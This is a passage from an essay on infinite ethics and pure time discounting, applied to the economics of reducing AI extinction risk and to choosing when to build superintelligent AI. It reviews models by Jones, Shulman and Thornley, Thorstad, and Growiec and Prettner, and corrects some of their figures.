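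If we discount for both time and place in an infinite universe, which of two worlds has the larger total can depend on how we shrink the two rates. Temkin compares two infinite worlds. In the first, the person at well-being level n lives at time n and in place n. In the second, the person at level n lives at time n + 1 and in place n − 1. Suppose we discount for distance from here and now, at a rate of δ per unit of time and k per place. The second world's total then exceeds the first's by about 2(k − δ)/(k + δ)². If δ is 2% and k is 1%, the first world is ahead by about 22 units, and if we swap the rates, the second is ahead by the same amount. Halving both rates doubles the lead.

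A comment on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *On infinite ethics* cites the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who thought such paradoxes arise when people take an infinite limit without specifying how they approach it. Specifying the approach gives an answer here, but a neutralist who cares about neither dates nor places has no reason to shrink one discount rate before the other.

### Limit-discounted utilitarianism

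For a single line of generations, Jonsson and Voorneveld (2018), in *The limit of discounted utilitarianism*, turn the idea of a shrinking rate into a full criterion. To compare streams x and y, they add up the discounted differences:

D(δ) = (x₁ − y₁) + (x₂ − y₂)/(1+δ) + (x₃ − y₃)/(1+δ)² + …

Stream x is at least as good as y if, for every negative number, D(δ) stays above that number once δ is close enough to zero. The discount disappears in the limit, so exchanging the well-being of any two generations makes no difference, a property called finite anonymity. The criterion also satisfies strong Pareto and Koopmans's stationarity. It leaves some pairs of streams unranked, as the impossibility theorems imply it must.

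Discounting ranks the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … above 0, 1, 0, 1, …. With a discount factor of β = 1/(1+δ), the first stream's total exceeds the second's by 1 − β + β² − β³ + … = 1/(1 + β). As the discount rate δ approaches zero, this difference approaches one half, so in the limit the first stream is better by half a unit.

Jonsson and Voorneveld explain this apparent remnant of time preference in another way. The stream 0, 1, 0, 1, … is 1, 0, 1, 0, … postponed by a generation, with a 0 put in front. They hold that postponing a stream makes it neither better nor worse if the generation put in front receives the stream's average, which here is one half. That generation receives 0, so the postponed stream is worse by half a unit. The requirement that it receive the average follows from more familiar principles. Suppose that putting c in front of 1, 0, 1, 0, … makes no difference. By stationarity,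 putting c in front a second time makes no difference either. The resulting stream, c, c, 1, 0, 1, 0, …, differs from the original only in its first two places, which total 2c instead of 1, so c must be one half.

They also prove that their criterion is the only one that fits this principle in a large class of cases. If a ranking satisfies strong Pareto and the compensation principle, and doesn't change when the same stream is added to both streams being compared, it must agree with theirs whenever the differences between the two streams have a finite sum or eventually repeat in a cycle.

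Under this criterion, swapping any two generations makes no difference to the value of a sequence, but rearranging all of them can. Someone who thinks the order of generations is wholly irrelevant will still object that 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … are equally good, though they would have to give up stationarity or strong Pareto to say so.

Some comparisons never settle as δ shrinks. Consider a stream with a gain of 1 in year 4, a loss of 1 in year 6, a gain in year 12, a loss in year 24, a gain in year 48, a loss in year 120, and so on, with ever longer gaps. Its discounted total keeps moving between about 0.75 and 1, so the criterion can't compare it with a single gain of 0.9 now. Jonsson and Voorneveld also consider only streams in which well-being stays within fixed limits. If well-being grew by 1% a year forever, the discounted total would become infinite before δ reached zero.

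### Rankings that never discount

Under the overtaking criterion, stream x is at least as good as stream y if, from some date on, x's running total is never lower than y's. In the project that costs 10 and yields 1 a year, the benefits repay the cost after ten years and the running total is positive from then on, so the project is worthwhile. The criterion can also rank streams that grow too fast for a discount to keep their totals finite. If two futures both grow by 3% a year and one always has 1% more well-being than the other, the richer one has the higher running total at every date.

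Overtaking cannot rank two streams when their running totals keep passing each other. For example, the stream 1, 0, 1, 0, … is ahead of the stream 0.4, 1, 0, 1, 0, … by 0.6 after every odd year and behind by 0.4 after every even year. Limit-discounted utilitarianism averages these differences and ranks the first stream higher by 0.1.

The overtaking criterion can also favour early benefits. The streams 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and 0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … both add up to 1, but the first counts as better because its running total is always ahead. A similar rule, the catching-up criterion, ignores leads that shrink to zero and treats the two streams as equal.

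Both criteria need an order in which to add things up. Dates have one, but people scattered through infinite space don't have an obvious order. Tarsney and Wilkinson use a principle that doesn't need one. They call anything at which value can occur, such as a person or a point in space and time, a value location. Their principle, Sum of Differences, compares two outcomes by subtracting one from the other at each location and adding up the results. It ranks them only if the sum comes out the same in every order. In their example, the outcomes are:

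| Location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Second outcome | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | … |

Both outcomes have infinite totals, but the differences between them add up to −1 + 1 + 1 = 1, so the first outcome is better. The argument for paralysis therefore fails at its last step. A finite change can make the world better even though it leaves the infinite total unchanged, because we can compare two worlds without comparing their totals.

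#### Choosing under uncertainty

Bostrom objects that a ranking of worlds is not enough for decisions, because we seldom know which world an act will bring about. To weigh a gamble, we also need to know how much better one world is than another. Wilkinson (2020) observes in *Infinite aggregation and risk* that few methods for ranking infinite worlds provide this measure.

Tarsney and Wilkinson extend their principle to deal with many of these gambles. For each location and each level of value, they multiply the level by the difference our choice makes to its probability, then add up the results. In one of Bostrom's cases, act A is certain to produce 1, 3, 1, 1, 1, …. Act B produces 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, … with probability p, and otherwise 1, 4, 1, 1, 1, …. The acts differ only at the second location, where the expected value is 3 under A and 4 − 3p under B, so B is better if p is less than one third.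 Bostrom reaches the same answer with hyperreal numbers, a number system that includes infinite quantities of different sizes, but they aren't necessary here.

### Adding up value in expanding regions

Sum of Differences cannot rank two worlds if one is better at infinitely many locations and worse at infinitely many others. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* compares a world that has a happy life in every place at time 0, and none later, with a world that has a happy life in every place at every time from 1 onward. The second seems far better, but it is worse at every place at time 0, so the differences include infinitely many losses as well as infinitely many gains.

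His solution, expansionism, is to start at a point in space and time, add up the differences between the two worlds within some distance of it, and then increase that distance without limit. One world is better if, from every starting point, it has the higher total in all sufficiently large regions. With places one unit apart along a line, the region within 10 units of a starting point at time 0 contains 21 happy lives in the first world and 148 in the second. The gap widens as the region grows, so the second world is better.

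At any stage, nothing outside the region has weight, as in Bostrom's ethics-free zone. But the region keeps growing, so every location eventually counts in full, and swapping the values at any two locations makes no difference. Wilkinson concludes that we can use the positions of events to compare infinite worlds without discounting any event.

Expansionism makes the arrangement of people matter. Suppose there is one person at every whole-number position on a line that is endless in both directions, and each person's well-being equals the number of their position. Everyone then gains one unit of well-being and moves two positions up the line. Each person is better off, but every position now contains one unit less than before. Position 5, for example, now contains well-being of 4. Expansionism ranks the change as a loss. Tarsney and Wilkinson point out that no theory can always count a change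 as an improvement when it is better for every person and as a loss when it is worse at every position. A utilitarian who cares about positions only because people occupy them will find it hard to favor the positions over the people.

Relativity causes another problem, since the regions depend on who measures them. Wilkinson uses Pythagoras's theorem to combine separation in space and time into a single distance. For an event five years from now and four light-years away, that gives √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4. For someone travelling towards the event at 80% of the speed of light, it is three years away and happens where they are, so its distance is 3. Observers moving at different speeds therefore add up value in different orders, and in some cases they rank worlds differently. Wilkinson thinks it would be absurd for the ranking to depend on the observer, but he argues that a modified version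 of the method gives every observer the same ranking.

### The part of the universe we cannot affect

Under Sum of Differences, a distant galaxy that is the same whatever we do contributes a difference of zero. So even in an infinite universe, the choice between Parfit's waste stores is still between one death and a million. As far as we know, we can affect only a finite region, because no influence travels faster than light and the universe will eventually run down into a state that cannot support ordinary life. We can therefore ignore everything outside that region when we compare our options.

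Tarsney and Wilkinson use this result to defend longtermism, the view that the best thing to do depends mainly on effects on the far future. The usual argument for longtermism adds up the well-being of enormous numbers of future people without discounting. That argument would fail if infinite worlds made such sums meaningless, but if our choices predictably affect only finitely many locations, the argument works as well in an infinite universe as in a finite one.

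In *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, Schwitzgebel (2023) suggests that our influence may be much wider, and that most actions plausibly have infinitely many good and bad effects. On some versions of current cosmology, for example, random fluctuations will go on producing brains, and even galaxies, long after the last stars have died. A small disturbance today might change which of them appear. Tarsney and Wilkinson accept this possibility but think we can usually ignore it. Nobody can tell whether breaking an egg this morning makes a given brain more or less likely to appear in a given place, so the probabilities we assign are the same either way and the differences are zero. Sum of Differences might be unable to rank the two actual outcomes, but the extended principle can still rank the choices given what we know now.

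That defence fails for infinite effects that we can predict. Our descendants might learn to create new universes, or to build computers that complete infinitely many steps in a finite time and simulate infinitely many minds. Tarsney and Wilkinson consider these ideas speculative but not impossible. If the resulting lives would all be good, raising the chance that they exist from 50% to 51% adds 0.01 of a life's value at infinitely many locations, which outweighs any finite consideration. This strengthens the case for longtermism, but also exposes it to the problem of tiny chances of endless benefits.

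Sometimes the extended principle gives no answer even though the choice is easy. Suppose an infinite population has a small chance of existing, and we can make it slightly more likely that everyone in it has a well-being of 2 instead of 1. The higher chance of 2 adds value at every location and the lower chance of 1 subtracts it, so the infinite sum depends on the order in which we add the terms. Tarsney and Wilkinson solve this by measuring value from a baseline of 1, which leaves only gains.

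Other cases are hard on any view:

- We can make an infinite population more likely to exist, but infinitely many of its members would have good lives and infinitely many would have bad ones.
- Our choice doesn't change how likely such a mixed population is, but determines which people it contains.
- We can influence whether an infinite society has levels of well-being of 2, 6, 2, 6, … or 3, 4, 3, 4, ….

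Sum of Differences and its extension rank none of these. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that some of the options may be genuinely incomparable, and that many real choices with long-term effects could be too. If so, they say, we would have good reason to abandon the theory that adds up everyone's well-being impartially. They consider pure time discounting as one alternative, but think its drawbacks are greater.

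If the people in these cases lived one after another, a discounter could rank all three. In the third case, the discounter would favour 2, 6, 2, 6, … at every δ below 100%, even as δ approaches zero. The first case is less reassuring, because the answer depends on whether a good life or a bad one happens to come first. If the lives are worth 1, −1, 1, −1, … in order of date, the population's discounted value is positive at every rate and approaches one half as δ shrinks. If each bad life comes just before a good one instead, the value approaches minus one half.

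## How the discount rate changes the case for reducing AI extinction risk

The usual argument for reducing the risk of extinction from AI doesn't involve infinite populations. It assumes that humanity will end eventually but might last a very long time first:

1. Advanced AI may cause human extinction within the next few decades.
2. If humanity survives that danger, the expected value of its future is enormous.
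3. Some measures available now would raise the chance of survival by a small amount, p.
4. The expected value of such a measure is p times the value of that future, which is far more than most other projects can achieve.

The pure discount rate, δ, affects the second step. Let v be humanity's total well-being in one year, and suppose it stays the same every year. Let h be the yearly chance of extinction once the danger from AI has passed. Each later year then has (1 − h)/(1 + δ) times the weight of the year before, and the whole series adds up to about v/(h + δ). Raising the chance of reaching those years by p is therefore worth about

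p·v/(h + δ)

Suppose a measure lowers the risk of extinction from AI by one percentage point, and the extinction risk after that is 0.01% a year. The measure is worth 100 years of humanity's well-being if the discount rate δ is zero, but only about one year if δ is 1%.

| Pure discount rate (δ) | Later hazard of 1% a year | Later hazard of 0.1% a year | Later hazard of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
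| 0 | 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 0.5 years | 0.9 years | 1 year |
| 3% | 0.25 years | 0.32 years | 0.33 years |

The discount rate makes a large difference only if humanity would otherwise be fairly safe. When the later hazard is 1% a year, raising δ from zero to 1% only halves the value of the measure, because extinction would probably cut the future short anyway. Similarly, for someone who discounts at 1%, it matters little whether the later hazard is 0.1% or 0.01%.

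A discount rate of 1% removes the astronomical part of the argument, but one year of humanity's well-being is still a great deal. With eight billion people, it is as much as in 100 million lives of eighty years. The discount rate also changes whose lives make up most of the total. Suppose the number of today's people still living falls evenly to zero over the next eighty years, while births keep the population constant. With a later hazard of 0.01%, people alive today account for 0.4% of the total when δ is zero, about a third when it is 1%, and more than 60% when it is 3%.

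### What people alive today should pay

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives no weight to future generations and asks how much Americans should spend for their own sake. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

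In his model, a single danger arrives after T years, and until then people spend a share s of GDP each year on reducing it. The risk that remains is

R₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(Ts)]

R₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and ξ is the fraction of that removable share that one full year's GDP would eliminate. Jones discounts at 1% a year and assumes that the benefit of extra consumption falls fairly quickly as people get richer (an η of 2). He solved the model for one baseline case and then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the other values at random from these ranges:

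| Assumption | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending (R₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share that spending could remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Fraction of that share removed by one year's GDP (ξ) | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger (T) | 10 | 5 to 20 |

In the baseline case, Jones found that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP across the simulations. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them and zero in 33%, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones put 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and said the right amount was far above current spending.

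These results are too high on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. After allowing for ageing and discounting, Jones values people's remaining life after the danger at about 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth only about 0.4 years of GDP. The error arises because he measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts ten years of spending as one. If we count all ten, the best amount at the baseline is zero, and any spending is justified in only about 15% of the simulations.

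The conclusion recovers if the danger is greater or if later people count. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With a risk of 5% and his other baseline values, the corrected model recommends about 8% of GDP a year. If the risk is 1% but people also care about one future generation, as numerous as the present one, it recommends about 5%. (Jones's own figure for that case was 29.5%.)

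The baseline also assumes, pessimistically, that removing half of the removable risk would take a year of American GDP, around $31 trillion. If governments have neglected the problem, the first few billion dollars may achieve much more than this suggests.

### A standard cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also start from the interests of people alive today but are more hopeful about what spending can achieve. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. It would include better protective equipment, monitoring for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They estimate that the programme would cost less than $400 billion and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

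In such a catastrophe, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points saves about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Even at a consumption discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, and about 80% of it goes to Americans who are already alive. The programme would pass a cost-benefit test at any rate up to about 12%.

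The discount rate hardly matters here because the benefits arrive so soon. The size of the reduction in risk, 0.1 percentage points, matters far more. Shulman and Thornley defend it only by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence and to judge whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley therefore expect more than twenty times as much from each dollar, although they spread the money over three dangers. They put the cost of the work on AI at no more than $10 billion. At a 7% discount rate, that part pays for itself if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 65,000. This seems a modest requirement, unless the research also speeds up the development of dangerous systems.

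#### Objections to counting lives this way

Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that the value people place on avoiding extinction equals the sum of what each would pay to avoid their own death. She tests this using spending on asteroid risk. By her rough estimate, the United States spent about $3 billion to lower by 1.2 in 100,000 the chance that an asteroid would wipe out its population within ten years. That comes to about $0.75 million for each American life saved on average, a tenth of the per-life figure she takes from Jones. She infers that the public either cares less about extinction than about the same deaths counted separately, or has trouble judging small probabilities.

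The comparison may explain why governments spend so little, but it isn't a good guide to what they should spend. A low cost per life might only mean that deflecting asteroids is cheap. Chevalier avoids this conclusion by assuming that further spending would be equally effective, which is doubtful once a country has a method that works. If voters misjudge small probabilities, their behaviour is also weak evidence of how much they value safety.

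She also warns that countries may leave others to pay, since no country can limit protection from extinction to its own citizens. This objection doesn't undermine Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the United States, because it counts only American lives. A smaller country would benefit less from the same spending and might reasonably wait for others to pay.

In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari questions researchers' estimates of the risk, which may reflect overconfidence or the wording of the survey. Lashkari also observes that most proposals for making AI safer would affect how quickly it develops, while Jones treats safety as something bought separately. If a measure delays useful technology, people alive today also lose the benefits of that technology, so they give up more than the money spent on safety.

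### What longtermism adds

If self-interest already justifies a safety programme, the discount rate mainly affects how much further to go. People alive today have on average perhaps forty years left, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth about 0.4 years of humanity's well-being to them. Someone who sets δ at zero and expects a later extinction risk of 0.01% a year would give up as much as 100 years' worth for the same reduction, or 250 times as much. With δ at 1%, the most they would give up is about one year's worth.

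Shulman and Thornley think this difference would have little effect on the risk in practice, because the most effective measures pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each measure reduces the amount of risk the next one can remove. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape ends in extinction, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes half a percentage point of risk, but then halving the other removes only a quarter of a point.

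The point about diminishing returns is sound, but it doesn't establish how much risk would remain after the cheap measures. If safety research and regulation would reduce the danger from AI from 10% to 9%, and only very expensive measures could reduce it further, the neutralist and the person concerned with the present would disagree about whether to pay to reduce the remaining 9%, which is nearly all of the danger.

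Shulman and Thornley also describe goods that help the far future but do little for people today. Their main example is a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. It would save hardly anyone now alive, so it fails a test based on self-interest. They would let longtermists persuade the public to care about such goods, and have the government fund them as far as citizens are willing to pay. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the refuges would have a budget of $1.65 billion a year.

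Shulman and Thornley oppose going further, because a government that demanded extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk would lose voters' support. Like Marglin's argument, this concerns what a democratic government should do, not which outcomes are better. Longtermism can also change which risks take priority. They cite estimates by Toby Ord that put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5%, but the chance that one permanently destroys humanity's prospects at 0.1%. Preventing nuclear war is therefore an excellent way to save lives now, but work on AI and engineered pandemics may do more for the far future.

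### When the danger never ends

The calculation at the beginning of this section assumed a high risk now and a low one later. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, shows how much depends on this. Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, each century is worth the same amount, and δ is zero. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is 1/r centuries. Removing the whole of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by r, so it is worth

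r × 1/r = 1 century

Under these assumptions, protecting the future is equally important whether the risk is high or low, though many people assume that a greater danger makes it more important. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but it also shortens the expected future in proportion, so the two effects cancel out. At a risk of 20% a century, the expected future is five centuries long, and at 0.1% it is 1,000 centuries.

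Pessimism about risk lowers the value of reducing it by a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth a twentieth of a century's value if the risk is 20%, but half a century's value if it is 2%. Thorstad finds a similar pattern if later centuries are better than earlier ones. If a century's value grows in proportion to the time elapsed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth half of the present century's value if the risk is 20%, and fifty times the present century's value if it is 0.2%.

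Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk could still be very valuable, but he disputes that it is astronomically more valuable than causes such as fighting poverty. A century of humanity's well-being is enormously valuable, but a measure that removes only a trillionth of the risk gains a trillionth of that value, and lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

However, the exact cancellation depends on temporal neutrality. With a positive δ, removing one year's hazard h is worth h·v/(h + δ). If δ is 1%, this is about 33 days of humanity's well-being when the hazard is 0.1% a year, and six months when it is 1%. Discounting already removes most of the far future's value, so a high hazard reduces the value of survival by less than it would without discounting. Preventing a greater danger is therefore more important than preventing a smaller one.

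#### High now and low later

Thorstad thinks the best reply is the time-of-perils hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. Suppose the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% a century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the same reduction is worth 2.8 centuries. If it lasts fifty, the reduction is worth only about 0.1, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety. The later risk matters as much as the length of the dangerous period. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% a century, the value falls from 16 centuries to 1.6.

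He is sceptical of several reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. People may become wiser, but he sees no evidence that they will become wise enough to make the risk hundreds of times smaller. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but technology also creates new dangers. For example, a method for deflecting asteroids could be used to aim one at Earth. Settlements on Mars would help against a supervolcano, but probably not against a hostile superintelligence.

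Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for instance by helping a single authority manage every other risk. This is a large omission for the present question, though it is hard to say whether including the possibility would strengthen or weaken the case for reducing AI extinction risk, because systems that can detect every new pathogen might also make pathogens easier to design.

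The possibility of lasting safety can matter a great deal even if it is unlikely. Suppose a measure lowers the risk from AI by one percentage point, and the later hazard has a 10% chance of being 0.01% a year and a 90% chance of being 0.2%. With δ at zero, the measure is worth 14.5 years on average, compared with 5 years if the higher hazard were certain. At a δ of 1%, the possibility of lasting safety raises the measure's value only from 0.83 to 0.85 years. The neutralist's estimate therefore depends heavily on the most optimistic forecasts, which the discounter can largely ignore.

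*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even a constant hazard may be much lower than people think. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought that Stern's estimate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If we give equal credence to 0.1% and 0.01%, preventing a one-percentage-point risk of extinction is worth 55 years on average when δ is zero. But this argument assumes that the present danger from AI is much larger than the usual yearly hazard, so it is another version of the claim that the risk will fall.

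### The Paradox of Doom

A high extinction hazard might also make people less willing to prevent extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) studies people who have no pure time preference but may die at any time. Each year, a selfish person faces a chance m of dying from ordinary causes and a chance M of dying because humanity ends. Delaying consumption by a year multiplies its weight by (1 − m)(1 − M), and the person has no reason to distinguish the two dangers.

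For someone who cares equally about all their descendants, the factor is just 1 − M if births exactly replace deaths, because others will enjoy whatever the dead person would have enjoyed. Extinction still lowers the factor because it leaves no one to replace the dead. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who learn of a higher extinction risk become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it.

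A higher risk of extinction weakens the case for ordinary long-term investments. A planner who learns that the annual risk of extinction is 1% instead of 0.1% has good reason to build fewer libraries, because people will probably have less time to use them.

The second half doesn't follow when the investment would reduce the hazard, because the chance of extinction then depends on whether the investment is made. A patient who learns that she has a serious illness may stop paying into her pension, but she shouldn't refuse an operation that would cure her.

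Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception for measures that people believe would lower the hazard. This exception covers most of the cases that matter for advice about AI, since people who propose safety research believe it will help. If AI poses a single danger and the later hazard is fixed, removing a 10% risk is worth ten times as much as removing a 1% risk, whatever δ is.

Some of the paradox remains if the danger recurs every year. With δ at zero, permanently halving an annual hazard of 0.1% adds 1,000 years to humanity's expected future, while halving a hazard of 1% adds only 100, because the hazard that remains is higher. But 100 extra years is still a strong reason to act. A high hazard also gives planners reason to prefer measures that work sooner. If the risk is 3% a year, research that takes twenty years has only a 54% chance of being ready in time.

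The paradox might correctly describe how people behave. People who feel doomed may stop planning and may doubt that any measure will work. Growiec and Prettner derive the effect from a model and do not test whether people who hear about extinction risk become less patient. In Jones's model, by contrast, selfish people face one danger that they can reduce, and a greater danger justifies at least as much spending. Which effect is stronger in practice probably depends on whether people think they can do anything about the danger.

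### Comparisons that do not depend on the rate

Some choices about the long run don't require a discount rate. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord represents the future as a curve of the value humanity achieves at each time, so the area under the curve is the total value. He compares ways of changing the curve. One of them, an enhancement, makes every later moment better by the same proportion. For example, better values might become permanent and make every year of the future 1% more valuable than it would have been.

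Reducing a near-term extinction risk has the same mathematical form. If a safety programme raised humanity's chance of surviving the next few decades from 80% to 81%, it would multiply the expected value of the future by 81/80, an increase of 1.25%. The programme is therefore better than the 1% enhancement, whether the future would last a thousand years or a billion.

Ord does not discount in this work, but the result holds at any discount rate δ. Each measure multiplies a discounted total by the same factors as an undiscounted one, so the total cancels when we compare the measures. People who disagree about δ, the later hazard and the number of future people can still agree that the safety programme is better, as long as they all expect the future to be good on the whole.

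This works only if the enhancement begins at once. If it begins after 100 years, it still improves 99% of the expected future when δ is zero and the later hazard is 0.01%, but only about 36% of the discounted total when δ is 1%. Ord also points out that many apparent enhancements would have happened later anyway, so their effect is temporary. A measure that prevents extinction is more likely to make a lasting difference, because extinction is permanent.

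The rate matters again when two measures change the future in different ways. Suppose one measure adds 2% of the present year's value to every future year, and another makes humanity's survival 1% more likely in relative terms. Suppose also that each year is as valuable as the present one for 200 years and ten times as valuable after that. With a later hazard of 0.01%, the second measure is about five times as valuable as the first when δ is zero, because it makes the better later years more likely. When δ is 2%, those years count for so little that the first measure is about 1.7 times as valuable as the second.

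Faster progress is another exception. Ord calculates that if humanity would last a million years, bringing all progress forward by one year is worth roughly as much as a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of survival. A positive δ makes it more important to get benefits early, so people with different discount rates can disagree about how much risk to accept for faster progress.

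## How the discount rate changes when to build superintelligent AI

Superintelligent AI could kill everyone, but it might also make people far richer or stop them ageing. Anyone deciding whether and when to build it has to weigh these gains against the danger. A higher pure discount rate, δ, gives less weight to the long future that extinction would destroy, but also to any gains that arrive late, so it can make a planner either bolder or more cautious.

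### Growth against the risk of extinction

In the simplest model of this trade-off in *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), consumption grows by 10% for each year that people run an advanced AI, but each year also carries a 1% risk of extinction. A year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. Running the AI for longer is worthwhile until this ratio reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less.

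How fast the ratio rises depends on η. If η is 1, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the ratio reaches 10, so people should run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year, they should never start. The pure discount rate makes no difference here, because Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at once, before the rest of the future begins.

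In his second model, society decides once whether to adopt AI, and adoption carries a single immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| η | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
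| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When η is 2, goods can only make people so well off, so even infinite consumption is worth surprisingly little. On Jones's scale, people today have a well-being of 6, and the maximum is 7. Ordinary growth would gradually take them towards 7 anyway, so AI only gets them there sooner.

Longer lives have no such limit. Jones adds up the well-being of everyone alive at each date and keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow. Suppose births are 1% a year, which makes his δ 2%. Without AI, the population is constant, and each person alive today corresponds to 1/0.02 = 50 discounted years of life, counting later generations. If mortality halves, the population grows by 0.5% a year and the 50 years rise to 1/0.015, or about 67. That gain alone would justify a 25% risk of extinction.

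Lowering δ can therefore either reduce or raise the acceptable risk. Suppose δ falls from 2% to 0.55%, with births still at 1% a year. If AI brings infinite consumption but no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when η is 2, because more of the future is at stake and ordinary growth would make most of it rich even without AI. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because the population would then grow almost as fast as its weight shrinks, making the discounted total eleven times larger than without AI.

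This last figure depends on a population that grows forever. In Jones's more modest example, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles their lifespans. A planner with a δ of zero would then accept a risk of up to 50%. But this assumes that the alternative is never to have AI. If people could get the same long lives a century later at much less risk, this planner would lose very little by waiting, since a century is a small part of a very long future.

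Jones left safety research out of the model, though he noted that it could justify a delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses during which the yearly risk from AI falls by 10% or 20% a year. A lower discount rate makes longer pauses worthwhile, because it reduces the cost of postponing growth and increases the value of surviving to enjoy it. (Houlden's table of the best pauses contained a programming error, and the corrected code recommends a pause in more cases.)

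### Accepting extinction at a later date

An AI might also make people rich for a while and then cause human extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, asked how late extinction would have to come for this to be better than never building the AI. If δ is zero and humanity would otherwise last forever, no date is late enough, because only the future without extinction has infinite value. If δ is positive, both futures can have finite value, and rapid early growth can outweigh the loss of everything after extinction.

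The result for a zero rate depends on the assumption that humanity would otherwise last forever. Suppose δ is zero but other causes bring a 0.2% risk of extinction each year, which acts like a discount rate of 0.2%. With an η of 1.5, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept certain extinction after about 3,570 years in exchange for AI that raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. Without the AI, humanity would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of lasting that long.

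Their main case uses the same η and growth rates with a δ of 3%. The planner would then accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, and an immediate risk of extinction only if it was at most 0.28%. These limits represent the same expected loss, because at 3% a year everything after the 196th year makes up about 0.28% of the future's discounted value.

Both figures depend heavily on how good life already is. Growiec and Prettner give life no value at a certain minimum level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. When η is 1.5, this means people already have more than 99.5% of the highest possible well-being, so growth can add almost nothing. It also means a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's work. With Jones's figure, the planner would accept an immediate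 risk of about 16%, or certain extinction after about 63 years. The conclusion that AI must be almost perfectly safe is therefore much less secure than it seems from the precise figures.

The next table uses an η of 1, so growth never stops adding to well-being. The first two columns of results are from Growiec and Prettner. The last column, calculated from their assumptions, shows how long the planner would wait to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

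| Pure discount rate (δ) | Highest immediate risk accepted | Earliest certain extinction accepted | Longest wait to remove a 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | after 85 years | 16 years |
| 3% | 45% | after 42 years | 8 years |
| 5% | 34% | after 30 years | 7 years |

A more patient planner accepts a higher immediate risk and waits longer for safety, but would accept AI that is certain to cause extinction only if the extinction came later. When η is 1, the gap in well-being between fast and slow growth keeps widening, so most of the gain from AI comes late. A patient planner is therefore willing to risk a great deal for that gain if the only alternative is to lose it forever, but has good reason to wait if it will still be available in sixteen years.

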